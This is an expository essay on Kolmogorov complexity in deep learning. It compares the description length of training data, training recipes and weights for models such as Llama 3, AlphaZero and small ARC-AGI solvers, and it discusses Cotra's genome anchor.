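Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or word fragments. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so storing the text as a plain list of tokens takes 17 bits per token. The training text therefore takes up about 32 terabytes, two thousand times the size of the weights.

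Compressing the training data narrows the gap but does not close it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a token with probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits under the best code. The model's loss per token is the average of this number over a text, so the model can in principle compress its own training text to that many bits per token. At 3 bits, a plausible figure for a model of this size, the 15 trillion tokens take up 5.6 terabytes, which is still 350 times the size of the weight file. For the recipe to be as short as the weights, the loss would have to fall to 0.0085 bits per token, or one bit for about every 117 tokens, and no model predicts ordinary text that well.

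Unpacking the text requires the trained model, but a receiver who already has that model doesn't need the recipe. The sender and the receiver can avoid this problem by training in step. Both start from the same random weights. The sender compresses the first batch of text with the untrained network, the receiver unpacks it, and both train on it. They now have identical, slightly better networks, which they use for the second batch, and so on. At the end, the receiver has all the text and the final weights. Statisticians call this prequential coding. If the model sees each text only once, the length of the message is the sum of the losses that the training program computes on each batch just before learning from it. The first batches take about 17 bits per token, but they are a tiny part of the whole, so the estimate of 5.6 terabytes is still about right.

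The ratio of data to weights depends strongly on the size of the model. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At 3 bits per token, the text takes up 5.9 terabytes and the weights take up 0.8 terabytes, so the data are only about seven times longer. If a network with 3 trillion weights were trained on the same text, its weights and data would be about equally long. But developers who build models of that size may well use more text, which would make the data longer again.

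### Who may treat the data as free

The conditional complexity $K(W \mid D)$ takes the data as given, so the recipe's bound on it counts only the code and the seed. For Llama 3 8B, this bound could be a few megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights. Leaving out the data is fair only if whoever uses the description already has them. Meta has its training text, but most people who download the weights do not, so for them the recipe's true length includes terabytes of text.

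Strassenburg and colleagues noted that a company whose photographs are already in another storage system needs to save only a reference to them. In their MobileNetV2 tests, the photographs made up more than 99.9% of the stored recipe. Without them, the recipe shrinks to less than 100 kilobytes, while the weights take 14.3 megabytes. The recipe's size also excludes the previous version of the model. *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution* (2025) uses the same approach for networks that evolve by random mutation. If every computer in the cluster already has the parent networks, a message with one parent's number and one random seed is enough to describe a child with any number of weights.

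Sharing the data among many models also reduces the space they take up per model. Storing 32 terabytes of text to describe one 16-gigabyte model makes no sense, but if a laboratory trains more than 2,000 such models on the same text, with different settings or seeds, the text and the short recipes together take up less space than the weight files. If the text is compressed to 3 bits per token, 350 models are enough.

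People who compare the genome with software disagree about whether code alone can describe what grows out of it. Deciding whether to count the training data also settles this dispute. Some object that nobody can recreate a document from the source code of Microsoft Word, or a language model without its training data, so the length of the code is a poor guide to the complexity of the result. Others reply that training code often contains far less information than the weights it produces, as one should expect, since learning gathers information that isn't in the code.

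Both are right about language models, where $K(W \mid \text{code, seed})$ may be many gigabytes and the missing information comes from the text, but wrong about AlphaZero. Its code, rules and seed are enough to rebuild the model, so the weights contain no further information in Kolmogorov's sense, although nobody could extract a good chess move from the rules without an enormous amount of calculation. A seed can't make up for missing data. Minecraft generates whole landscapes from a seed, but a player who wants a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to specify would have to try about $2^{100}$ seeds to find it. A seed normally supplies arbitrary detail. It supplies useful information only if it was chosen by a search, such as the genetic algorithm in *Deep Neuroevolution*, and a seed that gives a 100-bit specification needs about 100 bits itself.

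### Do the weights or the training describe the data better?

One can instead ask for the shortest description of the data. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) does this for image labels. Alice and Bob both have the images, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible, and she may use a neural network to do so. Without a network, each label takes 3.32 bits. If Bob has a network that gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the label takes only 0.015 bits.

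The simplest way to get a network to Bob is to send the weights, followed by whatever corrections he needs:

$$L = |W| + \sum_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_W(y_i \mid x_i)} .$$

Here $p_W(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network with weights $W$ gives to label $y_i$ for image $x_i$. In 32-bit format, the weights alone are many times longer than the list of labels. Most of those bits are unnecessary, because the network would work just as well with slightly different weights.

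A variational code is meant to avoid this waste. Instead of exact weights, Alice describes a probability distribution $\beta$ over weights, and a vaguer distribution takes fewer bits. The description takes $\mathrm{KL}(\beta\|\alpha)$ bits, where $\alpha$ is a starting guess that she and the receiver both know. She adds the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights are drawn from $\beta$. Training can minimize the total directly, so one would expect a very short message.

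With a prequential code, Alice sends no weights. Bob trains his own network on the labels he already has and uses it to decode the next block, as in the language-model case above. They agree on a random seed beforehand so that both get the same network. The table gives the message lengths in kilobits and each network's accuracy on new images. The two rows for sending weights leave out the bits needed to encode the labels, so the true lengths are greater.

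| Method | Handwritten digits | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential code | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

(For the variational code, Blier and Ollivier's text gives slightly worse figures than their table: 24.1 kilobits and 95.5% for the digits, and 61.6% for CIFAR-10.)

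Prequential coding compresses all 60,000 digit labels into about 500 bytes. The message also describes the final weights, because Bob can use it to reproduce the trained network if he has the images, the code and the seed. It is short because Alice uses bits only where the current network predicts a label poorly, and she doesn't have to send the noise in the weights, which Bob generates himself.

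None of this works if the labels are random. Ordinary training can make a network memorize random labels perfectly, but Blier and Ollivier show that any given code has a probability of at most $2^{-\delta}$ of saving more than $\delta + 1$ bits on them. Alice therefore still has to send the memorized labels almost in full.

The early part of the message takes many bits because a large network that has seen only a few images makes confident mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted labels better than chance after about 1,000 images, but the total message only became shorter than a plain list of the labels after 5,000. Switching to whichever network has been predicting best reduces the number of extra bits.

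It is still unclear why the variational code came out so long when training directly minimizes its length. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimization may get stuck, that the simple distributions they used for $\beta$ may fit badly, or that even the ideal version of the method may be too cautious. They tried several starting guesses $\alpha$ with similar results. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) has since proved that asymptotically optimal variational codes exist for Transformer encoders, a common type of network. This makes it less likely that the variational approach fails in principle, but the proof doesn't show how to find such a code by training.

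A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that two small, well-studied image collections were too few, and that a prequential code can't shuffle the data and so might make the network learn their order. The second objection is weaker, because Bob can shuffle and reuse examples as often as he likes once he has their labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) later applied both the variational and the prequential code to probes, small classifiers that test what information a larger network's internal signals contain.

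Recent work has tried to separate the part of the message that describes the network from the part that describes the labels. If the final network still assigns some labels low probability, the bits spent on encoding them describe noise in the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) therefore estimates the length of the final model as the area between the loss curve and the level where it flattens out. Blier and Ollivier had already suggested such a subtraction, but only as an interpretation, since every bit Alice sends encodes a label and none is set aside for the weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove a version of it. If the final network fits almost all its training labels, the average difference is an upper bound on the description length of the weights, given the images and the recipe. In their experiments on CIFAR-10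 and CIFAR-100, the difference also had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance.

For 60,000 digit labels, the prequential code is about two thousand times shorter than a code that sends the weights first, but this advantage seems to depend on having few data and many weights. For a language model's training text, sending the finished weights first is probably shorter. With Llama 3 8B, this takes 16 gigabytes plus the final loss on each token. Prequential coding saves the 16 gigabytes, but it encodes each token at the network's loss when that token first appeared in training, which is higher on average. An average excess of 0.0085 bits per token, the break-even figure from before, cancels the saving. An excess of 0.05 bits, which seems a cautious guess for a run that starts at 17 bits and improves to the end, adds 94 gigabytes.

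### The shortest recipe that works

The original recipe includes 10 megabytes of digit images. A recipe that only has to produce some network that recognizes digits can be much shorter. In 2018, Tongzhou Wang and colleagues introduced a way to find such recipes, called dataset distillation. They treat the pixels of a few artificial images as adjustable numbers. They train a network on these images for a few steps from a known starting point, measure its error on the real images, and adjust the pixels to reduce that error. After many repetitions, ten artificial images, one for each digit, were enough to train a small network to more than 90% accuracy.

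Ten images of 784 numbers each take 31 kilobytes in 32-bit format. The images don't look much like digits, and they work much worse from a different random start, which suggests that they encode a route from one particular set of starting weights to a good set. They are a compressed form of the weights as much as they are a training set. Finding them also requires all 60,000 original images, just as the genetic algorithm in *Deep Neuroevolution* needs test games to find its seeds.

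Blier and Ollivier report an even shorter description, which they derive from earlier work on the intrinsic dimension of networks. Instead of adjusting every weight, training may move only along a few random directions:

$$W = W_0 + A\varphi .$$

A seed generates the starting weights $W_0$ and the matrix $A$ of directions, so training only has to find the short list $\varphi$. Each number in the list is stored in 32 bits, which is probably more precision than necessary. For the digits, 290 numbers were enough to reach 90% accuracy. They take 9,280 bits, slightly over a kilobyte, and rebuilding the network requires no images. CIFAR-10 needed 2,900 numbers to reach 70%.

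For a network of this kind, the shortest known description combines a seed for the arbitrary part with a short list for the part that training had to find. This is shorter than either the weight file or the original recipe, but the network is less accurate, reaching 90% on digits, well below the 98% that ordinary training reaches. The list exists only for a network trained within the restriction from the start, so a kilobyte can describe some network that recognizes digits, but not an arbitrary one that has already been trained.

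## What does running time add to a short description?

AlphaZero's training recipe for chess takes up perhaps a megabyte, and its weights take up 94 megabytes. Producing the weights from the recipe took nine hours on five thousand chips. Kolmogorov complexity does not include that running time, because it is only the length of the shortest program that produces the output.

### How much a computation can add

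Suppose a deterministic program $p$ starts from a string $x$ and changes it step by step. To describe the string $x_t$ that exists after $t$ steps, it is enough to supply $x$, the program and the number $t$:

$$K(x_t) \le K(x) + |p| + \log_2 t + 2\log_2\log_2 t + c.$$

The two terms with $t$ account for the bits needed to write down the number $t$. They disappear if the program itself determines when to stop. A training script normally includes its number of steps as a setting, so the recipe's length already includes these bits. AlphaZero's step count, 700,000, takes 20 bits. Training therefore adds no complexity beyond that of the code, the data and the seed, no matter how long it runs.

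Stopping a program at an arbitrary moment can add information, but adding much this way takes an impractical number of steps. A counter that starts at zero and adds one at every step will eventually pass through every string of 1,000 bits, most of which have no short description. Reaching a typical one takes about $2^{999}$ steps, and the 1,000 bits come from the choice of when to stop.

The same accounting applies to programs that can produce many different outputs. Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, prove that, for generators of landscapes and other video game content, the complexity of the most complex possible output is tied to the number of possible outputs. If there are $N$ outputs, $\log_2 N$ bits are enough to pick out any one of them, so no output's complexity exceeds the length of the generator's code plus $\log_2 N$ bits. At least one output must need about $\log_2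 N$ bits, because there are too few shorter programs to produce all $N$. These bounds do not depend on how long the generator takes to run.

### Where information comes from and when it becomes usable

Some people who compare genomes with software make a claim that seems to contradict this. They argue that simulating how a protein folds takes a great deal of computation, but folding creates no design information, since random DNA gives random proteins that fold into something useless. They think an algorithm that learns over a lifetime, however, does produce useful information that was not in the DNA.

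Both folding and learning are computations, so the limit above applies to both. It also applies to information about something in particular. The information that $x$ contains about $y$ is the number of bits that $x$ saves in a description of $y$, or $I(x:y) = K(y) - K(y|x)$. For any program $f$,

$$I(f(x):y) \le I(x:y) + K(f) + c,$$

because anyone who has $x$ can compute $f(x)$ and use that. Leonid Levin published laws of this kind in 1974 under the name of information nongrowth. Let $y$ be the vocabulary of Finnish. A genome contains next to no information about it, so a brain that developed from the genome alone would contain next to none either. An adult Finn's brain contains a lot, and all of it came in through the senses. Learning adds information to what was in the genome, but adds nothing to what was in the genome and the experience together.

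AlphaZero received no outside experience, so this explanation does not fit it. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and a short program could find it by playing out every possible continuation, although no computer could ever finish running that program. Training reduced the time it takes to find a good move.

To account for running time, one can allow only programs that finish within $t$ steps and write $K^t(x)$ for the length of the shortest one that prints $x$. If the limit is one second, the shortest known program for AlphaZero's weights contains all 94 megabytes, or somewhat fewer after compression. If the limit is nine hours on five thousand chips, a one-megabyte program is enough. According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), Kolmogorov had suggested studying how program length depends on the time allowed, and the physicist Charles Bennett considered this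 more robust than the length of the shortest program alone.

The claim about learning is right if "new" means new to the genome or the code, or newly accessible, but wrong if it means that the computation itself was the source of what is new. Learning also differs from protein folding, but running time doesn't explain the difference. A learning algorithm compares its results with data or with the outcome of a game at every step, and the folding of a single protein involves no such comparison.

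### Levin's Kt

Levin proposed a measure that charges for running time as well as length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p\,\{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p) : U(p) = x\,\},$$

where $t(p)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes. The logarithm makes sense in view of the search method that goes with it. Levin search looks for a program that passes some test, without knowing in advance how long the program is or how long it runs. In phase $i$ it gives every program of length $l$ a budget of $2^{i-l}$ steps. There are at most $2^l$ programs of that length, so each length uses up at most $2^i$ steps. A program that needs $t$ steps first finishes when $i$ reaches $l + \log_2 t$. Its score in Levin's measure is therefore the phase in which the search finds it, and every further phase takes about twice as long.

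For example, the small program *levin-count-inputs* searches for a way to count the ones in a 100-bit string. The solution is 15 bits long and needs 402 steps, and $15 + \log_2 402$ is about 23.7. The search finds it in phase 24, when 15-bit programs first get 512 steps.

For a neural network, the charge for time is almost nothing. Training runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations) add

$$\log_2 10^{25} = 25 \times 3.32 \approx 83 \text{ bits},$$

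about as much as ten characters of code. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per weight per training token, which gives about $4 \times 10^{25}$ for the largest Llama 3 model, or two bits more. If the computer needs a thousand elementary steps for each operation, that adds another ten. Copying out a finished weight file is not free either. For Llama 3 8B it takes some $10^{11}$ steps, or 37 bits, against 79 bits for the training. The difference of 42 bits could never decide a comparison between files of many gigabytes, so in practice $Kt$ and $K$ favour the same description. This suits someone who has to search blindly, since one more unknown bit in the program costs as much as a doubling of its running time. But as a record of what training costs, $Kt$ is close to useless.

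### Logical depth

Bennett wanted to capture something else. A random sequence and a row of zeros both seem trivial, whereas the digits of π or a living body seem to result from a long history. His first idea was to define the depth of a string as the running time of its shortest program. This is fragile, because a program only a few bits longer might run a billion times faster. A more robust version allows $s$ bits of slack:

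$$D_s(x) = \min\,\{\,t(p) : U(p) = x,\ |p| \le K(x) + s\,\}.$$

*A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) uses a version of depth that takes into account all programs that print a string. Let $m(x)$ be the sum of $2^{-|p|}$ over all programs $p$ that print $x$, which is the probability that a program generated by coin tosses prints $x$, and let $m_t(x)$ be the same sum over the programs that finish within $t$ steps. The depth of $x$ at significance level $2^{-b}$ is the smallest $t$ for which $m_t(x)/m(x)$ reaches $2^{-b}$. In Bennett's final definition, a string is deep if every program that prints it in a reasonable time can itself be compressed. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) explains that Bennett proved this definition nearly coincides with an earlier one, with the same time and at most a logarithmic change in the slack.

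A slow recipe doesn't make its product deep if there is a fast one of similar length. For example, the shortest program for the first ten billion digits of π may use the extremely slow series from the first section, but a few kilobytes of slack make room for faster formulas, so the depth of those digits is a matter of hours at most.

If we allow programs up to ten megabytes longer than the shortest one, a program that copies out AlphaZero's weights is too long to qualify, and the fastest known program that qualifies is the training run. Unless a faster one exists, the depth of the weights is the full amount of computation that went into them. Depth is uncomputable, like $K$, so no general method can rule out a faster program.

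Llama 3 8B's training text is far longer than its weights, so its shortest known description is the compressed weight file, which unpacks in seconds. As far as anyone can tell, the model therefore has low depth, although its training took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* lists it as a flaw of depth that a highly organised object may have a low value because its Kolmogorov complexity is high. Measuring depth relative to the training data avoids this problem. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) defines the depth of one string relative to another as the time the shortest program takes to compute the first from the second. Given the training text, a training recipe of a few megabytes is much shorter than the weight file, so the model's relative depth includes the training computation.

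| String | Shortest known description | Computation needed to print it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GB of coin tosses | 4 GB | copying |
| 4 GB of starting weights from a seed | a few kilobytes | minutes at most on one computer |
| First 10¹⁰ digits of π | a few kilobytes | hours on one computer |
| AlphaZero's chess weights | about 1 MB | nine hours on 5,000 chips |
| Llama 3 8B | about 11 GB | unpacking |
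| Llama 3 8B, given its training text | a few megabytes | about 7 × 10²³ operations |

Bennett also proved a slow-growth law, under which a deterministic process can't quickly turn a shallow string into a deep one, and a random process has only a small chance of doing so. Kolmogorov complexity can grow quickly, as *Organized Complexity* (2016) points out. A device that records electrical noise can add gigabytes of complexity in seconds. The paper also relates the law to the intuition that biological, cultural and technological evolution need time to create new structures, though Bennett's theorem is only about programs and strings.

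The length of a description and the computation behind it are separate quantities. Changing the number of steps in a training script from a thousand to a billion multiplies the FLOP by a million but adds only about 20 bits to the script. No formula gives the most computation that a given length allows, because the longest running time among halting programs of $n$ bits grows faster than any computable function of $n$. The FLOP of a run limit the description's length only trivially, since a program can't read more bits than it has time for. So we can't infer from the human genome's 750 megabytes how much computation evolution performed, or how much a child's brain performs while learning, and we can't infer from an estimate of either how many bits went into a brain.

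### A search for networks with short programs

Levin search can look for a program that prints a network's weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber tried this in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997). His network had 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single output, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. In the first task, the output had to be the number of ones, so every weight had to be 1. In the second, the output had to be the sum of the positions of the ones, so each weight had to equal the position of its input. The search had only three training examples for each task.

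Ordinary training fails here because infinitely many sets of weights fit the three examples, and a weight whose input is 0 in all three never changes. Schmidhuber's method instead generated random programs in a language of 13 simple instructions, giving short programs more time than long ones. It loaded the weights each program printed into the network and kept the program only if the network got all three examples right.

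Piepenbrock and Brugman, in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, repeated both experiments with a systematic search instead of a random one. For the first task they ran 74 programs and found two solutions, each only four numbers long. One of them, 1 0 2 0, copies memory cell 0 to the output and jumps back to the beginning. Cell 0 contains a 1, the code for the output instruction, so the program prints its own first instruction a hundred times. The solution to the second task is eight numbers long, and the search found it after 16,733 attempts. All of these networks also gave correct outputs for new inputs.

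Schmidhuber's abstract claims results that no earlier neural network algorithm could match, but only on "certain toy problems where it is computationally feasible". Larger problems are infeasible because there are too many candidate programs. In *levin-count-inputs*, which searches for the counting program itself rather than for weights, each additional instruction multiplies the number of candidates by eight. A laptop tried 770,603 of them in about a second to find a program of five instructions. At that rate, trying every program of twenty instructions would take about 50,000 years, and a real training recipe has millions of bits. The choice of language also matters. When Piepenbrock and Brugman replaced the output instruction with one that writes to a chosen weight, the shortest solution became one number longer and the search needed nearly seven times as many runs.

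*The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) gives a general limit for methods that learn about a candidate program only through its score, such as Levin search and evolutionary algorithms. For these methods, the structure supplied in advance plus the logarithm of the remaining search must be at least a certain fraction of the target's Kolmogorov complexity. The minimum search therefore grows exponentially with the amount of necessary structure that isn't built in beforehand. Gradient descent gets more than a score from each test, because it learns which direction to change every weight, but it doesn't look for short programs.

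Later work gave up some generality. *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, by Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber, replaced the machine language with a list of frequency coefficients. A few coefficients set the strengths of a few waves, and the sum of the waves gives the weights. This helps when neighbouring weights are similar. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* includes the 1997 method among several approaches that are attractive in theory but did not lead directly to a practical way of training large networks.

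### Small weights and short programs

Most training already includes a mild pressure towards simplicity. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little after each step, so weights that do not help to reduce the error end up close to zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that in a certain type of network, the smallest weights that can do a job are tied to the shortest program that can do it:

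$$N(f) \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}, \qquad N(f) = \min_\theta \sum_i \left|\frac{\theta_i}{\delta}\right|^p .$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between neighbouring values that a weight may take. A network's weight norm in units of $\delta$ is $\sum_i |\theta_i/\delta|^p$, where $\theta_i$ are the weights and $p$ is usually 2. $N(f)$ is the smallest such norm among all networks that compute the function $f$. If every weight is 0 or $\delta$, the norm is the number of nonzero weights. The sign $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ goes to infinity. The same formula holds for a network that takes no input and prints a fixed string.

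One half of the proof turns a network into a program. A network with $k$ nonzero weights has at most $k$ units that do anything, so it takes about $\log_2 k$ bits to say where each nonzero weight belongs, and about $k \log_2 k$ bits to describe the whole network. The other half turns a program of $n$ bits into a network. Musat encodes the program in the positions of the nonzero entries of a large matrix that is almost entirely zero. There are so many possible patterns of positions that about $n/\log_2 n$ nonzero entries are enough. A small circuit reads the pattern, and the rest of the network simulates a computer that runs the program. Each nonzero weight contributes about $\log_2 n$ bits through its position and hardly any through its value.

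The formula holds only in the limit. For a million-bit program, it gives 50,000 nonzero weights. Musat's construction, taken literally, uses about 380,000, because a correction term nearly cancels the logarithm at that size.

The network must also be able to imitate any computer. It applies the same layers repeatedly until it halts, its working memory grows as it runs, and its weights have a fixed precision. Nothing limits the number of loops, so the theorem, like $K$, does not account for running time. The looped network with the smallest weights that plays exactly like AlphaZero might well contain the rules and the training code and repeat all the training before every move. Musat leaves limits on time and memory for later work.

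Even without such limits, the theorem describes only the best possible network. With a suitable strength of weight decay, that network compresses its training data about as well as the shortest program would. But no general procedure can find the smallest norm, because such a procedure would yield ever higher lower bounds on $K$, which is impossible for the reason Chaitin gave. Musat does not discuss which networks gradient descent reaches. Drawing weights at random does not obviously favour short programs either. As the networks get larger, either almost none have a small norm, or almost all never print anything.

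## Does the genome correspond to a model's weights?

Synapses seem a more natural counterpart to weights than the bytes of a genome, because synapses and weights both set the strength of connections and both change as the system learns. The argument for comparing weights with the genome is that evolution can change a genome but cannot directly change a synapse.

### Training as evolution

Evolution tries out slightly different genomes. Each one builds a brain, the brain learns for a lifetime, and only the genome passes to the next generation. Evolution therefore had to search only the small space of possible genomes, and Cotra argues that human researchers might be able to search a similarly small space.

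The size of the search space matters because of her formula for the computation that training requires:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, or second of work at human speed. $H$ is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Training needs $K P^{\alpha}$ such stretches of experience, or data points, where $P$ is the number of parameters. In one worked example, Cotra sets $K$ to 1,700 and $\alpha$ to 0.8. Under the genome anchor, $F$ centres on $10^{16}$, ten times her central estimate for a human brain, and $H$ lies between one and 32 years. Only $P$ is small, so training has to simulate whole lifetimes of a brain-sized model, but relatively few of them.

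The horizon is long because Cotra expects a transformative model to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and hand-written training algorithms are nowhere near that. Professional StarCraft players practise for a few years, whereas DeepMind's program AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play. She therefore expects researchers to rely on meta-learning. Ordinary training, the outer loop, would search for a network that has its own, better way of learning, the inner loop. She guesses that natural selection improved animals' learning in the same way over hundreds of millions of generations, and that it took about a generation to find out whether one animal learned better than another. The full comparison looks like this:

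| Biology | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Evolution | Training |
| Genome | Weights, which stay fixed after training |
| A lifetime | One training episode, or one session of use |
| Learning during life | Changes in the network's activations |
| An adult's synapses | The activations that have built up so far |

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network calculates while it works.

### Learning while the weights stay fixed

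A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next step, so they can serve as memory. Suppose such a network plays two slot machines with unknown odds for 100 rounds, then starts again with two new machines, and training adjusts its weights after each game. A fixed preference for the left machine gains nothing, because the odds change from game to game. The weights that score well carry out a strategy, such as trying both machines, keeping a tally in the activations and settling on the better one. After training, the network can find the better of two new machines within a few dozen rounds, without any change to its weights.

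Large language models acquired a similar ability, called in-context learning, without anyone designing games for the purpose. If a prompt contains a few examples of how to use an invented word, the model can usually use the word correctly. Its weights don't change, so nothing about the word carries over to the next session. Cotra knew that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had this ability, but did not think it went far enough. It seemed to her that GPT-3 managed only tasks that a person would already know how to do from the description and could finish in under a minute.

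### Can activations hold as much as synapses?

One objection to this comparison is that a network normally has more weights than activations, whereas a brain has at least 130,000 synapses for every byte of the genome. The objection holds for recurrent networks. If every unit connects to every other, $n$ units need $n^2$ weights, so a network with 750 million weights has only about 27,000 activations to use as memory.

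Language models, by contrast, store a set of numbers for every token they process, so their memory grows with the length of the text. One version of GPT-2 has 774 million weights, almost exactly the genome anchor's figure. For each token, it stores two lists of 1,280 numbers in each of its 36 layers, or 92,160 numbers in total. The table compares the memory of several networks with their weights. The last two rows are hypothetical.

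| Network | Context in tokens | Weights | Numbers in memory | Memory ÷ weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | any | 750 million | 27,000 | 0.00004 |
| GPT-2, 774-million version | 1,024 | 774 million | 94 million | 0.12 |
| GPT-3 | 2,048 | 175 billion | 4.8 billion | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 8 billion | 8.4 billion | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, longer context | 1 million | 8 billion | 66 billion | 8 |
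| GPT-2, longer context | 1 million | 774 million | 92 billion | 120 |

In 2020 language models' activations also took up less space than their weights, as the objection says. That is no longer true in general, because contexts have grown several hundredfold. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on a weekly comparison of models, lists a context of about a million tokens for every model in the top ten of its overall ranking. The exact ratios of activations to weights are unknown, because the developers mostly don't publish the number of weights and some newer designs store less per token. To store as many numbers as a brain has synapses, the 774-million-weight version of GPT-2 would need a context of about a billion tokens, which would take about eleven years to read at the speed Cotra assumes.

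Space is a poor measure of what a network has learned, however. A program that has the weights and the text can recalculate the whole memory, so

$$K(\text{memory} \mid \text{weights}) \le |\text{text}| + c.$$

A million tokens at 17 bits each take up about 2 megabytes. The 66 billion numbers in the table fill 131 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but they contain at most those 2 megabytes of information that was not already in the weights. A million tokens is also only about four days of reading, so the objection is stronger when it is about experience than when it is about storage. A person learns for decades, and no current context comes close to that length. This is one reason others prefer to match a lifetime of learning with a training run, and the genome with the recipe.

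### A transformative model with 750 million weights

Cotra gives two interpretations of the genome anchor. In one, researchers in 2020 could have designed, within two to five years, an architecture that needs only about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters for a transformative model. In the other, they would train an ordinary, much larger network, and the genome would only limit how much of the training data needs a long horizon.

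Cotra is quite sceptical that researchers could quickly design such a compact architecture, mainly because of the ratio of operations to parameters. In a simple network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per run, and typical architectures perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter per run. A model with 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters that performs 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second would perform about 13 million of them per parameter. An ordinary network is a very general tool, and its designers don't have to understand much about how brains work. She argues that cutting the number of parameters by a factor of over a million would be a large step towards ordinary programming, and that researchers would need much more specific knowledge to do it.

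She adds that researchers would already be using such architectures if they were easy to find, because they would save a lot of training computation. Even if someone found one, there is little evidence that gradient descent could find good weights for it. Training might take a less direct path, or need far more data per parameter than it does for today's networks.

Researchers have since built networks that test parts of this argument. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million weights. It solves puzzles by keeping a draft answer and a set of working notes in its activations. In each cycle, it revises the notes six times, then uses them to revise the answer once. It runs three cycles per round for up to 16 rounds, so the same two layers run up to 3 × 7 × 16 = 336 times per answer.

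The model's main test was ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The model works on a canvas of 30 by 30 cells, so each weight takes part in about 670 operations per cell and 600,000 per answer. This is about 20,000 times less than the genome anchor requires if each cell counts as a step, but only about 20 times less if a whole answer does.

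Jolicoeur-Martineau's model got 44.6% of the answers right on the public test puzzles and 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The language model DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, got 15.8% and 1.3%. Grok 4, for which the paper gives 1.7 trillion weights, got 66.7% and 16.0%.

*Less is More* also offers some evidence on whether gradient descent can train a network that reuses its weights so heavily. The network solved 87.4% of difficult test Sudokus when training followed the gradient through a complete cycle of seven runs, but only 56.5% when training used a common shortcut that follows the gradient only through the last runs. Training has to store every intermediate result, so following the gradient through a cycle of 13 runs needed more memory than the hardware had. Doubling the number of cycles instead lowered the score slightly. Using four layers instead of two, with about the same total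 computation, lowered it to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorize too much when there are so few training puzzles, but has no theory to support this.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a published copy of the model and found that recursion contributed little once the network was trained. The first recursion step alone gave 38.25% accuracy, and further steps raised this to only 40.5%. Voting across variants of each puzzle mattered more. The model answers a thousand variants, with colours swapped or the grid rotated or shifted, and the most common answer is chosen. Without the vote, accuracy dropped from 40% to 29.25%.

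Roye-Azar and colleagues' most important finding for the genome comparison is that accuracy fell to zero when they replaced the puzzle's correct identification number with a blank or random one. The model has a table with a separate list of numbers for each puzzle, and training adjusts these lists along with the weights. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains why accuracy fell. The model sees a test puzzle's example pairs only during training, and they can influence the answer only through that puzzle's list. The network therefore learns a new puzzle through training, not through its activations. In the comparison with biology, evolution would have to run again before the network could attempt a new puzzle.

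The table also makes the figure of 7 million weights less impressive. *Less is More* gives each variant of each puzzle its own list of 512 numbers. With a thousand variants of each of the 960 puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and a related collection, the table would hold about 490 million numbers, or 70 times the number of weights.

CompressARC, which Liao and Gu (2025) describe in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, is even smaller, with 76,000 weights. It starts from random weights on every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, without the solution. It is trained to find the shortest description of the puzzle's known grids. The description consists mostly of two seeds, one for the network's random input and one for correcting its errors, and gradient descent can minimize an estimate of their length. The network also fills in the missing grid, and Liao and Gu expect it to do so sensibly when the description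 is short. After 2,000 training steps per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles.

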